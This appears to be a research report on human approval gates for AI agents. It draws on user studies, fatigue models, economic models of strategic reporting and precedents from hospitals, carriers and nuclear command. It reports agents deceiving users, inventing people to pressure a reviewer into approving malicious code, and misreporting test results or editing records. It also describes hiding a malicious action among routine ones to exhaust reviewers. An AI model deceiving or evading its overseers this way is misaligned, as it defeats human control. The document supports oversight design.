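More information clearly helped people catch harmful actions. It is less certain that the last display worked better than the full log, because the estimated range includes zero difference and the analysis was not preregistered. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people did equally badly with both displays, approving seven of 30 harmful requests with each.

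People with the fullest display refused more sound actions as well as more harmful ones. At the invented firm, where one change in 100 is harmful, a check using either the first display or the fullest would break even if a harmful change lost the firm about 18 times what a sound change gained it. The fullest display catches many more harmful changes, but on these small numbers it blocks about as many sound changes for each harmful one caught as the first display does.

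### When harmful requests are rare

Half the requests in that experiment were harmful, and few real approvers face anything close to that. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there. This worries people who train baggage screeners and radiologists, because both groups search images that almost never contain what they are looking for.

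The effect may not fully apply to approving commands, because approvers read text rather than search a picture. The approval experiments only partly support it. One of them, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions.

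| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate | Sound requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | Not published |

The catch rate was far lower in Anthropic's experiment, where only one request per session was harmful, which is consistent with the effect. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a lower catch rate than Yan's participants even though a larger share of their requests was harmful, which is the opposite of what the effect would predict. The experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and what counted as harm. None of them isolated the effect by varying how rare harmful requests were while keeping the rest the same. Some of the actions counted as harmful in Yan's experiment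 were also mild. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. Without that action, Yan's catch rate rises to about 68%.

Approval rates can be misleading. Yan's participants approved about 73% of all requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code users, but they also faced far more requests that they should have refused.

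If people do miss more when harm is rare, approval is harder to justify than the break-even calculation above suggested. With one harmful change in 1,000, lowering the catch rate from 80% to 13.6% raises the break-even ratio from 62 to 367. A more reliable agent would then weaken the case for reviewing everything, because reviewers would have fewer harmful changes to catch and would miss a larger share of them.

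### Fewer prompts did not make people more careful

Yan's experiment offers limited evidence that fatigue is not the whole problem, because people did no better when they answered fewer requests. A second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out as needing a decision, including all seven extra ones. They blocked 53.9% of the extra actions, a slightly smaller share than the people who answered all 18 prompts.

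A third group of 35 people wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. People may also have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't confirm that. This comparison is less reliable than the others because some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, and they answered only the prompts their own rules produced.

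The experiment shows that shortening an already short list of prompts does not by itself make people read carefully. It does not show that fatigue is harmless, because eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone.

### Confident and wrong

People who miss an error often feel no doubt, so they may not think to ask for help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests missed. The instructions had warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

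This was a review of finished work, not an approval gate, but it shows who tends to catch faults. Programmers who found the fault had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If that holds more widely, Bainbridge's worry about fading skill matters a good deal, because approvers gain the ability they need by doing the work, not by supervising agents.

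A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers who had just seen the agent's code fail its tests caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task. When a faultless task came between the two, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Better displays can add to false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned version of the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. The new version helped the 12 participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to how often they judged the agent's answer correctly. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old version. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is a form of automation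 bias in which the approver checks whether the method sounds sensible and treats that as a check of the result. Mitchell and colleagues point to a related bias, anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and an approval prompt always shows the AI's decision first.

People do even worse when the agent is working against them. In experiments with 303 participants, only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Are You Sure?*).

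### When people do stop harm

Reviewers do catch some harmful actions. In Yan's experiment, 27 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Most people can see what is wrong with that without technical knowledge, and the prompt stated it in plain words.

Supervision also helped against websites that use manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or misleading default choices. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they were supervising an agent. This was largely because they were cautious and often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Ending a task this way protects the user, but it counts as a false refusal if the task was sound.

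Real reviewers have stopped serious attempts too. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, the human reviewer for a volunteer-run software project refused malicious code from an AI agent that had invented people to press for its approval. However, AISI's *Incident Report* warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Can more approval make a system less safe?

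*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how the number of approval requests affects whether a reviewer catches dangerous actions. In the model, software gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions go ahead without review, but a low one sends the reviewer so many requests that they approve dangerous actions anyway.

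The model describes fatigue with a formula. After ℓ earlier reviews, the reviewer's catch rate is

r(ℓ) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request, and settles at 20% after 40 more.

Turan ran this on 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of which needed approval or ought never to run:

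| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The peak follows from the formula. If an action has probability q of being dangerous and the reviewer's current catch rate is r, sending it to the reviewer catches q × r dangerous actions on average. But it also lowers the catch rate by two percentage points on every later action until the rate reaches its floor. If D dangerous actions are still to come before then, the reviewer will miss 0.02 × D more of them on average. The request is worth making only if q × r is greater than 0.02 × D. With a catch rate of 60% and ten dangerous actions still to come, the reviewer should see an action only if it is more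 than one-third likely to be dangerous.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a strict policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A policy that sends only 26% keeps the reviewer alert until the attacker has added about 100 routine actions, after which its protection also weakens.

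Turan acknowledges that these results come from a model. The fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, and its shape almost guarantees a peak below full review. No human reviewers took part. Turan instead used three AI personas to estimate how much reviewers disagree about risk. They agreed only moderately, with the pragmatic persona calling 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than an approver would normally see.

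Anthropic's figures allow a rough check with real people. Suppose the duty engineer at the invented firm catches 17% of harmful changes in the first 50 requests of a shift and 5% in the remaining 142. Reviewing all 192 then catches about 8%. If software sent the engineer only the 50 requests it rated riskiest and let the others run, the engineer would catch 17% of the harmful changes among those 50. This is better than reviewing everything only if the 50 contain at least 48% of all the harmful changes. Picking 50 at random would capture about 26% of them, so reviewing fewer requests helps only if the software selects much better than chance.

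## Why might a central approver be told less than they need to know?

A central approver, and any software that picks out risky requests for them to review, can work only from what the request contains. The team that wants the change usually decides what goes into the request, and may have reasons to leave things out. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s, and there is some direct evidence from hospitals where doctors must phone for permission to prescribe certain antibiotics.

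### Why reports come out vague

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Their aims partly overlap, and in the simplest version they differ by a fixed amount, b.

Suppose a team at the invented firm needs between 0 and 100 extra servers. Every number is equally likely, and only the team knows the true one. The duty engineer decides how many servers the team gets and wants to give it exactly what it needs. The team wants ten more than it needs, because spare servers make its work easier and another department pays for them. Those ten extra servers are a tenth of the 100-server range, so b is 0.1.

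The team would soon stop reporting honest numbers. If the engineer believed the team's figure, the team would add 10 to it. An engineer who expected this would subtract 10, and the team would then add 20. Crawford and Sobel show that in any stable outcome, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

With b at 0.1, the team can credibly report only "low" or "high", and the line between them falls at 30 servers. If the team reports "low", the engineer grants 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. If it reports "high", the engineer grants 65. A team that needs exactly 30 servers wants 40, which is 25 away from both grants, so it has no preference between them. Teams that need fewer prefer 15 and teams that need more prefer 65, so no team gains by lying.

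In general, the line between two ranges falls at ½ × (1 − 4b). It reaches zero when b is ¼, and at that value or higher the team's reports contain no information.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses the same example and measures the receiver's loss as the average squared error. A range of width w has an average squared error of w² ÷ 12, so the engineer's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about 0.031. With no information, the engineer would grant 50 servers every time, and the expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The reports remove a little under two-thirds of that loss.

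The vagueness hurts the team too. Because the engineer allows for the exaggeration, the team gets the number of servers it needs on average, without the extra ten it wants. It also gets 15 servers when it needs 29. Its expected loss is the engineer's plus b², or about 0.041. Both would be better off if the team could commit to telling the truth, but once it knows how many servers it needs, it has a reason to overstate the number.

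### Keeping the decision or handing it over

The engineer could instead let the team decide. The team would take ten servers too many every time, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.01, which is about a third of the loss when the engineer decides using the team's reports. But if the team wanted 30 extra servers, letting it decide would lose 0.09, while ignoring it and granting 50 would lose 0.083.

The last column of the table shows a compromise in which the team takes whatever it likes up to a cap.

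| Extra servers the team wants | Ranges it can report | Loss if the engineer decides on reports | Loss if the team decides | Loss if the team decides up to a cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 (cap of 95) |
| 10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 (cap of 90) |
| 20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap of 80) |
| 30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap of 70) |

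*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the person in charge should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to that person's own uncertainty. The case for delegating is therefore strongest when the subordinate knows much more and wants nearly the same thing. But if the team still wants ten extra servers and the engineer already knows that it needs between 40 and 60, granting 50 without asking anyone would lose only about 0.003, so the engineer should keep the decision.

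A cap does better than either pure arrangement in every row, and by a wide margin when the team wants 30 extra. The cap works only if the engineer doesn't intervene below it. When a team that wants 30 extra takes 50, the engineer can work out that it needs only 20 and will be tempted to cut the allocation to that. If that happens, the team will ask for more next time, and its reports will become vague again. Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than delegating fully would, unless the conflict is extreme.

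These results assume that the team already has the information. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves their own interests. An expert who can only advise knows that the listener will discount self-serving information, so in some settings they learn things that are equally useful to both. Asking for advice then works better than delegating the decision. At the invented firm, a team that has to convince the duty engineer might check how its change affects other teams, which it would have no reason to do if it could go ahead without approval.

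A central approver can see when two teams' requests conflict, but the teams may tell the approver less than they tell each other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a company whose divisions must suit local conditions and also fit with one another. As coordination becomes more important in the model, division managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. Decentralising can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. For example, two teams whose servers back each other up may be more frank with each other about a planned restart than with the duty engineer who has to approve it.

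### When the answer is only yes or no

An approver usually decides yes or no rather than choosing a quantity, such as a number of servers, and this changes Dessein's result. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) study an approver who must accept or reject a project on the advice of someone who gains from acceptance.

A version of their model fits the invented firm. Suppose a team knows how likely each of its changes is to be sound, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The firm gains 1 from a sound change and loses 1 from a harmful one, so an engineer who knew the chances would approve every change above 50%. The team gains an extra 1 from a sound change for meeting a deadline, so it wants to go ahead with every change above 33%.

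The team recommends all of those changes. The engineer learns only that the team recommends a change, and knows that such changes are sound 67% of the time on average. The engineer therefore approves them all, which is the best available choice, even though the engineer would refuse a quarter of them with the team's information. The outcome is the same as if no approval were required.

When the conflict is more serious, the approver does better by keeping the decision, but only by rejecting everything. Suppose each change has a 0 to 80% chance of being sound, and the team wants its changes so badly that it recommends any with a chance above 10%. Only 45% of the recommended changes are then sound, so the engineer should reject them all, including the good ones.

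An approval gate improves on delegation more usefully when the approver has separate information about the project. Garfagnini and colleagues show that such an approver does better by hearing the team's recommendation and then deciding than by handing doubtful cases to the team. The approver can refuse a recommended change when the other evidence looks bad enough. They also find that this works better than requiring both sides to vote yes. Under that rule, the team can be less careful with its vote, because it counts only if the approver also accepts.

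An approver who knows only what the team reports therefore adds little. At the invented firm, giving the duty engineer a way to inspect the server directly may help more than asking teams for longer explanations.

### Overload and initiative

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but an uninformed superior who did so might pick something worse. An uninformed superior therefore approves the subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority.

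Overload produces this result even when the approver is attentive. A superior responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each one, and so endorses many proposals that a better-informed superior would reject. The engineer at the invented firm, who has two minutes for each request, would still be formally in charge of every change but may be right to accept a proposal that looks reasonable.

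Giving the engineer more time would restore some control but could discourage the teams from doing their own analysis. In the model, the superior and the subordinate both investigate, and the subordinate's findings matter only when the superior has found nothing. If the superior finds the answer in a share E of cases, the subordinate's incentive to investigate is proportional to 1 − E. When the engineer raises that share from 20% to 60%, the team's benefit from doing its own analysis falls by half.

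Close control can also lead subordinates to withhold information. Suppose the team has information that would make the engineer's own investigation easier. The team gets its favourite option whenever its own research succeeds and the engineer's does not. Sharing the information makes this outcome less likely, because the engineer is then more likely to find and impose a different option. Aghion and Tirole show that the team gains from sharing only if it benefits enough from the engineer's choice.

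For example, suppose the team's research succeeds 60% of the time. The team should share what it knows if the engineer's preferred option gives the team, on average, 80% of the benefit of its own favourite, but say nothing if that option gives only 30%. If the team held the decision itself, it would always gain from a better-informed engineer, because it could follow the engineer's suggestion when its own research failed and ignore it otherwise.

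In Aghion and Tirole's model, the team withholds information so that the engineer will interfere less, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model it shades its report to get a better answer to one request. Both effects are weak when the team and the engineer want much the same thing. When their interests are close and reporting takes effort, subordinates may even report more than independent agents would.

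Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded, because busy superiors leave room for initiative. This conclusion depends on their basic model's assumption that the subordinate's favourite project always does the superior some good on average, so the worst result of approving it unread is a missed improvement. That assumption is risky for AI agents, because an unread approval at the invented firm might let an agent delete the customer records.

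They do consider the case where some projects would harm the superior. An uninformed superior can then require proof that a proposal won't harm them before approving it, but this works only if they can verify the proof. For the invented firm, that could mean the engineer approves a deletion only when the system itself confirms that a backup exists, without having to know which files the team should delete.

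The loss of initiative also depends on the kind of decision. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. There, more checking makes people behave better. Their warning applies when someone must first find out what the right action is. Stopping agents from sending customer data outside the firm shouldn't make anyone less willing to investigate, but letting an approver second-guess every choice of server settings might.

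Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the superior reviews decisions afterwards. The subordinate acts without permission, and the superior reverses the action only if letting it stand would do more harm than reversing it. This gives subordinates more reason to investigate than prior approval does, while still giving the superior some protection.

### Doctors who phone for approval

People can pass on bad information even when they have no conflict of interest. Sah argues that communication between people always loses or distorts some facts and nuances of judgement, so hiring more people or reorganising them can't produce perfect decisions. Evidence from hospitals shows how large the problem can be, though it seldom shows whether people pass on bad information strategically or by mistake.

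Many hospitals run an antimicrobial stewardship programme, which tries to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use and slow the spread of resistant bacteria. In some hospitals, a doctor who wants a restricted drug must first phone a specialist, describe the patient and get approval. The specialist often depends on the caller's description, much as the duty engineer depends on a team's request.

*Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2006) compared what callers reported at one such hospital with the patients' medical records. In 39% of the calls (margin of error 31% to 48%), there was a clinically important inaccuracy in at least one type of information, such as which antimicrobial drugs the patient was already taking.

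The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high when a surgical team called as when another service did, and about twice as high when a doctor training in infectious diseases answered as when a pharmacist did. Pharmacists may have asked more precise questions or taken calls about simpler cases. If the questions made the difference, an approver has some influence over how much callers get wrong.

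The study does not show that anyone lied, since a tired doctor describing a patient from memory could make the same mistakes. To tell error from strategy, we would need to know whether the inaccuracies mostly made approval more likely, because honest mistakes should sometimes make it less likely too.

These inaccuracies appear to have affected decisions. *Effect of communication errors during calls to an antimicrobial stewardship program* (2007) asked an expert panel to judge the specialist's recommendations in 200 approval calls, using case descriptions drawn from the medical records. The panel reached agreement on 163. The odds of an inappropriate recommendation were 2.2 times as high after an inaccurate call, and 7.5 times as high when the error was about microbiology results, such as which bacteria the laboratory had found.

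The panel's most common objection was that the patient didn't need antimicrobial treatment. These specialists had the expertise to refuse requests, and it was their job to do so. The comparison is observational, so part of the gap could come from cases that were both harder to describe and harder to treat, although the researchers adjusted for other factors. The link was much stronger for laboratory results, which makes sense because those results often determine the right drug. This suggests that an approver with little time should check the few facts on which the decision depends.

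### When the rule changes the records

An approval rule can also affect what people record for other purposes. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections*, by Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, describes a sudden and lasting 30% rise in recorded hospital-acquired infections that accompanied a new antibiotic control programme at a university teaching hospital. Calfee explained in *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* that the threshold for diagnosing these infections had changed and that some of the cases were borderline.

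A plausible explanation is that doctors who had to justify a drug became more willing to record infections they would previously have treated without naming. They need not have invented any infections. The hospital kept the programme, which was reducing costs and the pressure towards resistance, but its infection figures were no longer comparable with earlier ones.

This is also a reason for caution about the 39% figure, because Linkin and colleagues assumed the medical record was accurate. If doctors also shape the record to support a request, what they say on a call can match it and still mislead the specialist.

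The same thing could happen at the invented firm. If the duty engineer approves urgent security fixes quickly and questions everything else, teams will start describing more changes as urgent security fixes. The engineer will then have a less accurate picture of the requests, and anyone who later counts security problems from the records will count too many.

### Orders placed after the desk closes

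Someone who doesn't want to explain a request to an approver can wait until approval isn't required. LaRosa, Fishman and Lautenbach (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, investigated whether doctors did this at a hospital where they could order restricted drugs late at night without prior approval. The paper calls the suspected tactic "stealth dosing".

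Between 10 and 11 p.m., 57% of antimicrobial orders were for restricted drugs, compared with 49.9% at all other hours. Many of the late orders did not survive for long:

| | Ordered between 9 and 10 p.m. and later continued | Ordered between 10 and 11 p.m. and later continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Surgical patients** | 98.1% | 60.0% |
| **Other patients** | 84.2% | 70.8% |

The figures suggest that many of the late orders conflicted with guidelines or were unnecessary. They are weaker evidence that doctors deliberately waited. Specialists had already screened the earlier restricted orders, so more of those would probably have continued even if no doctor had delayed an order on purpose. The rise in the share of restricted drugs is harder to explain that way, but it is only about seven percentage points, and patients who need new treatment late in the evening may differ from those treated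 during the day.

Relaxing a rule at night doesn't always lead doctors to save their orders for the evening. They didn't start doing so when another hospital loosened its overnight restrictions on two drugs, meropenem and micafungin. Overnight orders gradually increased, but they varied so much from week to week that the cause is uncertain, and the pandemic shortened the observation period.

Staff may also be able to avoid a firm's approval process for AI agents completely. An employee who expects a refusal or a long wait could run an agent from a personal account, paste the result into the firm's system and present it as ordinary work. A hospital pharmacy can count the restricted drugs it hands out at 10.30 p.m., but the firm's approval log would have no record of this use. If requests fall after a firm tightens its rules, staff may be using agents less, or they may have stopped reporting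 their use.

In the models above, people withhold information when they expect the approver to use it against their interests. Strict rules alone don't necessarily lead them to do so. A strict rule that is applied quickly and predictably may give people less reason to hide information than a mild one that keeps them waiting for hours.

### When the agent writes the summary

An AI agent that proposes an action often also writes the description that the approver reads. Mitchell and colleagues list several ways that description can be wrong. The agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions, and its reports can conceal failures. It can also misrepresent what a tool returned, for instance by reporting that a test passed when it did not. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, so the agent that writes the final summary may not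 have received an important fact.

People often take these accounts at face value. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A plan that is accurate when the agent writes it can be wrong twenty steps later.

The economic models only partly fit AI agents, which have no department budget to protect. An agent may still produce slanted summaries, because it works on instructions from a team that wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If developers treat people's approvals as a sign of good work, they may reward descriptions that win approval, whether or not those descriptions are complete.

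An agent's errors are also harder to allow for than a team's. The duty engineer knows that the team wants more servers than it needs, and can discount its report. Nobody can apply a similar discount to an agent's summaries if they are accurate for weeks and then one omits a deletion. Asking the agent to be candid may not help either, because it may have no accurate record of its mistake.

Adding approvers does little if they all read the same summaries. Suppose that, of every 100 harmful changes at the invented firm, 30 come with a summary that hides the harm completely. The engineer catches 80% of the other 70 and none of these 30, so the overall catch rate falls from 80% to 56%. A second engineer who reads the same summaries, and whose errors on the other 70 are independent, raises it to about 67%. The rate can't exceed 70%, however many more engineers the firm adds.

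The approver therefore needs some evidence that the agent did not write, such as the exact command, which helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, or a record kept by the server. That record is independent only if the agent can't edit it. Researchers in the antibiotic study could compare each caller's account with a medical record, but an agent with broad access to a server may be able to write both the request and the record.

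## Which decisions do safety-critical organisations keep at the top, and which do they push down?

Nuclear plants, navies and airlines had to decide who may approve or stop a dangerous action long before AI agents existed. They often require senior leaders to approve such an action but let even the most junior person present stop it.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed Normal Accident Theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory sorts systems by how tightly coupled and how complex they are. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure in one part soon spreads. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned for.

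A system can have either property without the other. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the examples of a dam and a university. When part of a dam fails, people can understand what happened but can't isolate the failure. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision.

| | Failures spread slowly | Failures spread fast |
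| --- | --- | --- |
| **Parts interact as expected** | Most manufacturing: either arrangement can work | Dams: central control |
| **Parts interact unexpectedly** | Universities: people on the spot decide | Nuclear plants: both seem necessary |

A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time to confer and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. When a system is complex, several small failures can combine in a new way that only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of, so it needs local control. A nuclear plant needs both, and the entry describes having both at once as "difficult, and perhaps impossible".

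The invented firm's servers could also have both properties. Suppose one agent restarts a database. A second agent detects errors and sends the traffic to a backup server, and a third detects that the backup is filling up and proposes to delete old files. Each step looks sensible, and the sequence takes three minutes. The duty engineer is the only person who sees all three requests, but only the team that runs the backup knows that those files have no other copy.

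Perrow found that risky systems usually favoured centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer, although immediate central responses to failures also had advantages. The only clear solution was to redesign the system, which usually made it less efficient. Air traffic control did this to some extent with rules that keep aircraft well apart, which loosened the coupling so that one controller's mistake is less likely to cause a collision.

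### Who decides on a flight deck

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous operations very reliably despite these pressures. The best-known example is flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, which Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

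Flight operations on an aircraft carrier ran almost as if everyone held the same rank, even though carriers have a steep formal hierarchy and their officers can enforce orders in ways no civilian manager can. The researchers expected formal orders and salutes, and often found them. But officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing in person and by phone, and a superior decided only when they could not agree, which was rare.

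On the deck, events moved too fast for anyone to consult the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor there had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations when circumstances called for it. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor who was wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right.

One senior officer described these arrangements as "overlays" that the crew placed over the formal structure at different times, and many officers changed roles several times a day. Later high-reliability researchers drew from this the general principle that people follow the hierarchy in routine work, but under pressure decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem.

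Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw officers hoard information. Officers of the same rank competed for good ratings, but each of them gained when the ship did well and suffered when their unit did badly. Their interests were therefore close, and the economic models in the previous section predict honest reports in that case. But the researchers also described a "can-do" Navy that was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready until the situation had become serious.

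This way of working requires a great deal of training. Almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months, so nearly everyone aboard is teaching or learning a job. Most officers can do several jobs. During a landing, up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship may listen to the same channel for departures from the normal routine, which they can recognise only if they know the routine well. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

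For their fieldwork, the researchers followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched a third ship's first sea trials. The researchers talked to personnel of all ranks, and acknowledged that they had seen only a few aspects of operations. They did not report how often junior sailors stopped flight operations, or how often those sailors were right to do so.

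### Is a carrier really the hard case?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the safety of aircraft carriers is consistent with Perrow's theory, because carriers aren't both complex and tightly coupled. Researchers observed them in peacetime, when a ship can delay or divert aircraft and cancel flying in bad weather. The crews also understood their technology almost completely.

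A carrier seems to be loosely coupled in some operations and tightly coupled in others. A landing has some slack, since a pilot who gets a signal to abort can usually go round and try again. The deck has less, because aircraft stand so close together that parking them badly can stop any of them from moving. One of the Berkeley researchers, practising on the ship's model of the deck, jammed it so badly that on the real deck the crew would have had to push an aircraft into the sea.

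Dulac and colleagues also believe that wartime pressure would weaken these safety practices, though their evidence is thin. They cite the grounding of the Enterprise as a sign of the effects of combat conditions, but Rochlin and colleagues link that accident to a difficult training exercise.

Their most useful observation is that a junior sailor can abort a landing but can't order one. The conditions for aborting are also fairly simple. This power is much narrower than a general right to act on local knowledge. Dulac and colleagues warn that when there is time to consult, people who act alone in a complex and tightly coupled system can cause an accident, because each sees only part of the system. In the server example above, even if each team had been free to act on what it knew, the first team still wouldn't have known what the restart would set off.

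### Nuclear weapons and the problem of "always" and "never"

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem behind this arrangement to a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). He said a country must be sure both that its weapons will always be available when its leaders want them and that nobody will ever use them by accident or without authority.

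Several safeguards serve the "never" side. Crews must confirm that an order comes from the national leadership. Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon disabled until someone enters the right code. Two-person rules stop anyone from acting alone with a weapon. On the "always" side, the government spends heavily on communications that can survive an attack and trains every level of command to be ready.

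Specialists call protection against unauthorised use "negative control" and the guarantee of a response "positive control". The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) also distinguishes assertive systems, in which leaders keep hold of the weapons, from delegative systems, in which they give commanders more power to use them. Some states may move from one to the other as a crisis develops.

Improving one kind of control can weaken the other. If leaders authorise commanders in advance to use the weapons, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing the leaders, but a confused or disobedient commander becomes more dangerous. If leaders keep every code to themselves, the weapons may "fail impotent", in Feaver's phrase, when the country needs them.

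An approval gate for AI agents is a form of negative control, meaning that it blocks actions nobody has authorised. When nobody answers a request, it also blocks actions the firm needs. A firm that counts only the harmful actions its gate has stopped does not measure how often this happens.

Some reformers want other cabinet members to certify a nuclear launch order in certain circumstances. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues against multiple authorisation, even when the president's stability is in doubt, because extra safeguards tend to make the weapons less usable when speed matters. Giving the decision to one person prevents anyone else from using the weapons and avoids waiting for a committee.

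The president still depends on others to carry out the order, and the military trains them to refuse an illegal one. Engineers have long been able to build a launch system that doesn't need those people. Feaver told the senators that every generation of leaders has considered such a system foolhardy, because people bring risks but can also reduce them.

Feaver also described a "paradox of control". The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of stopping them from doing their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds. The leaders may not know about these workarounds or understand their effects. Reviews of the US system found such problems with rules and people more often than they found faulty equipment. These workarounds resemble those of the doctors who may have ordered restricted drugs after the approval desk closed, except that here the people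 in charge may still believe they have full control.

### Permission given before the emergency

Reactor operators and pilots work under detailed rules, but the law lets them break those rules in an emergency without first asking the regulator.

A US nuclear plant's licence contains technical specifications that limit how operators may run the plant. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets the company holding the licence depart from them in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and if no obvious alternative within the rules would protect the public adequately. Paragraph (y) requires approval before anyone takes the action, but a licensed senior operator at the plant can give it.

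The regulator proposed this power after the Three Mile Island accident, when operators needed to shut off tanks of pressurised water before the nitrogen in them entered the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this need, and the technical specifications prohibited shutting off the tanks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982) noted that the existing rules allowed no deviations and that companies were understandably reluctant to break their licences.

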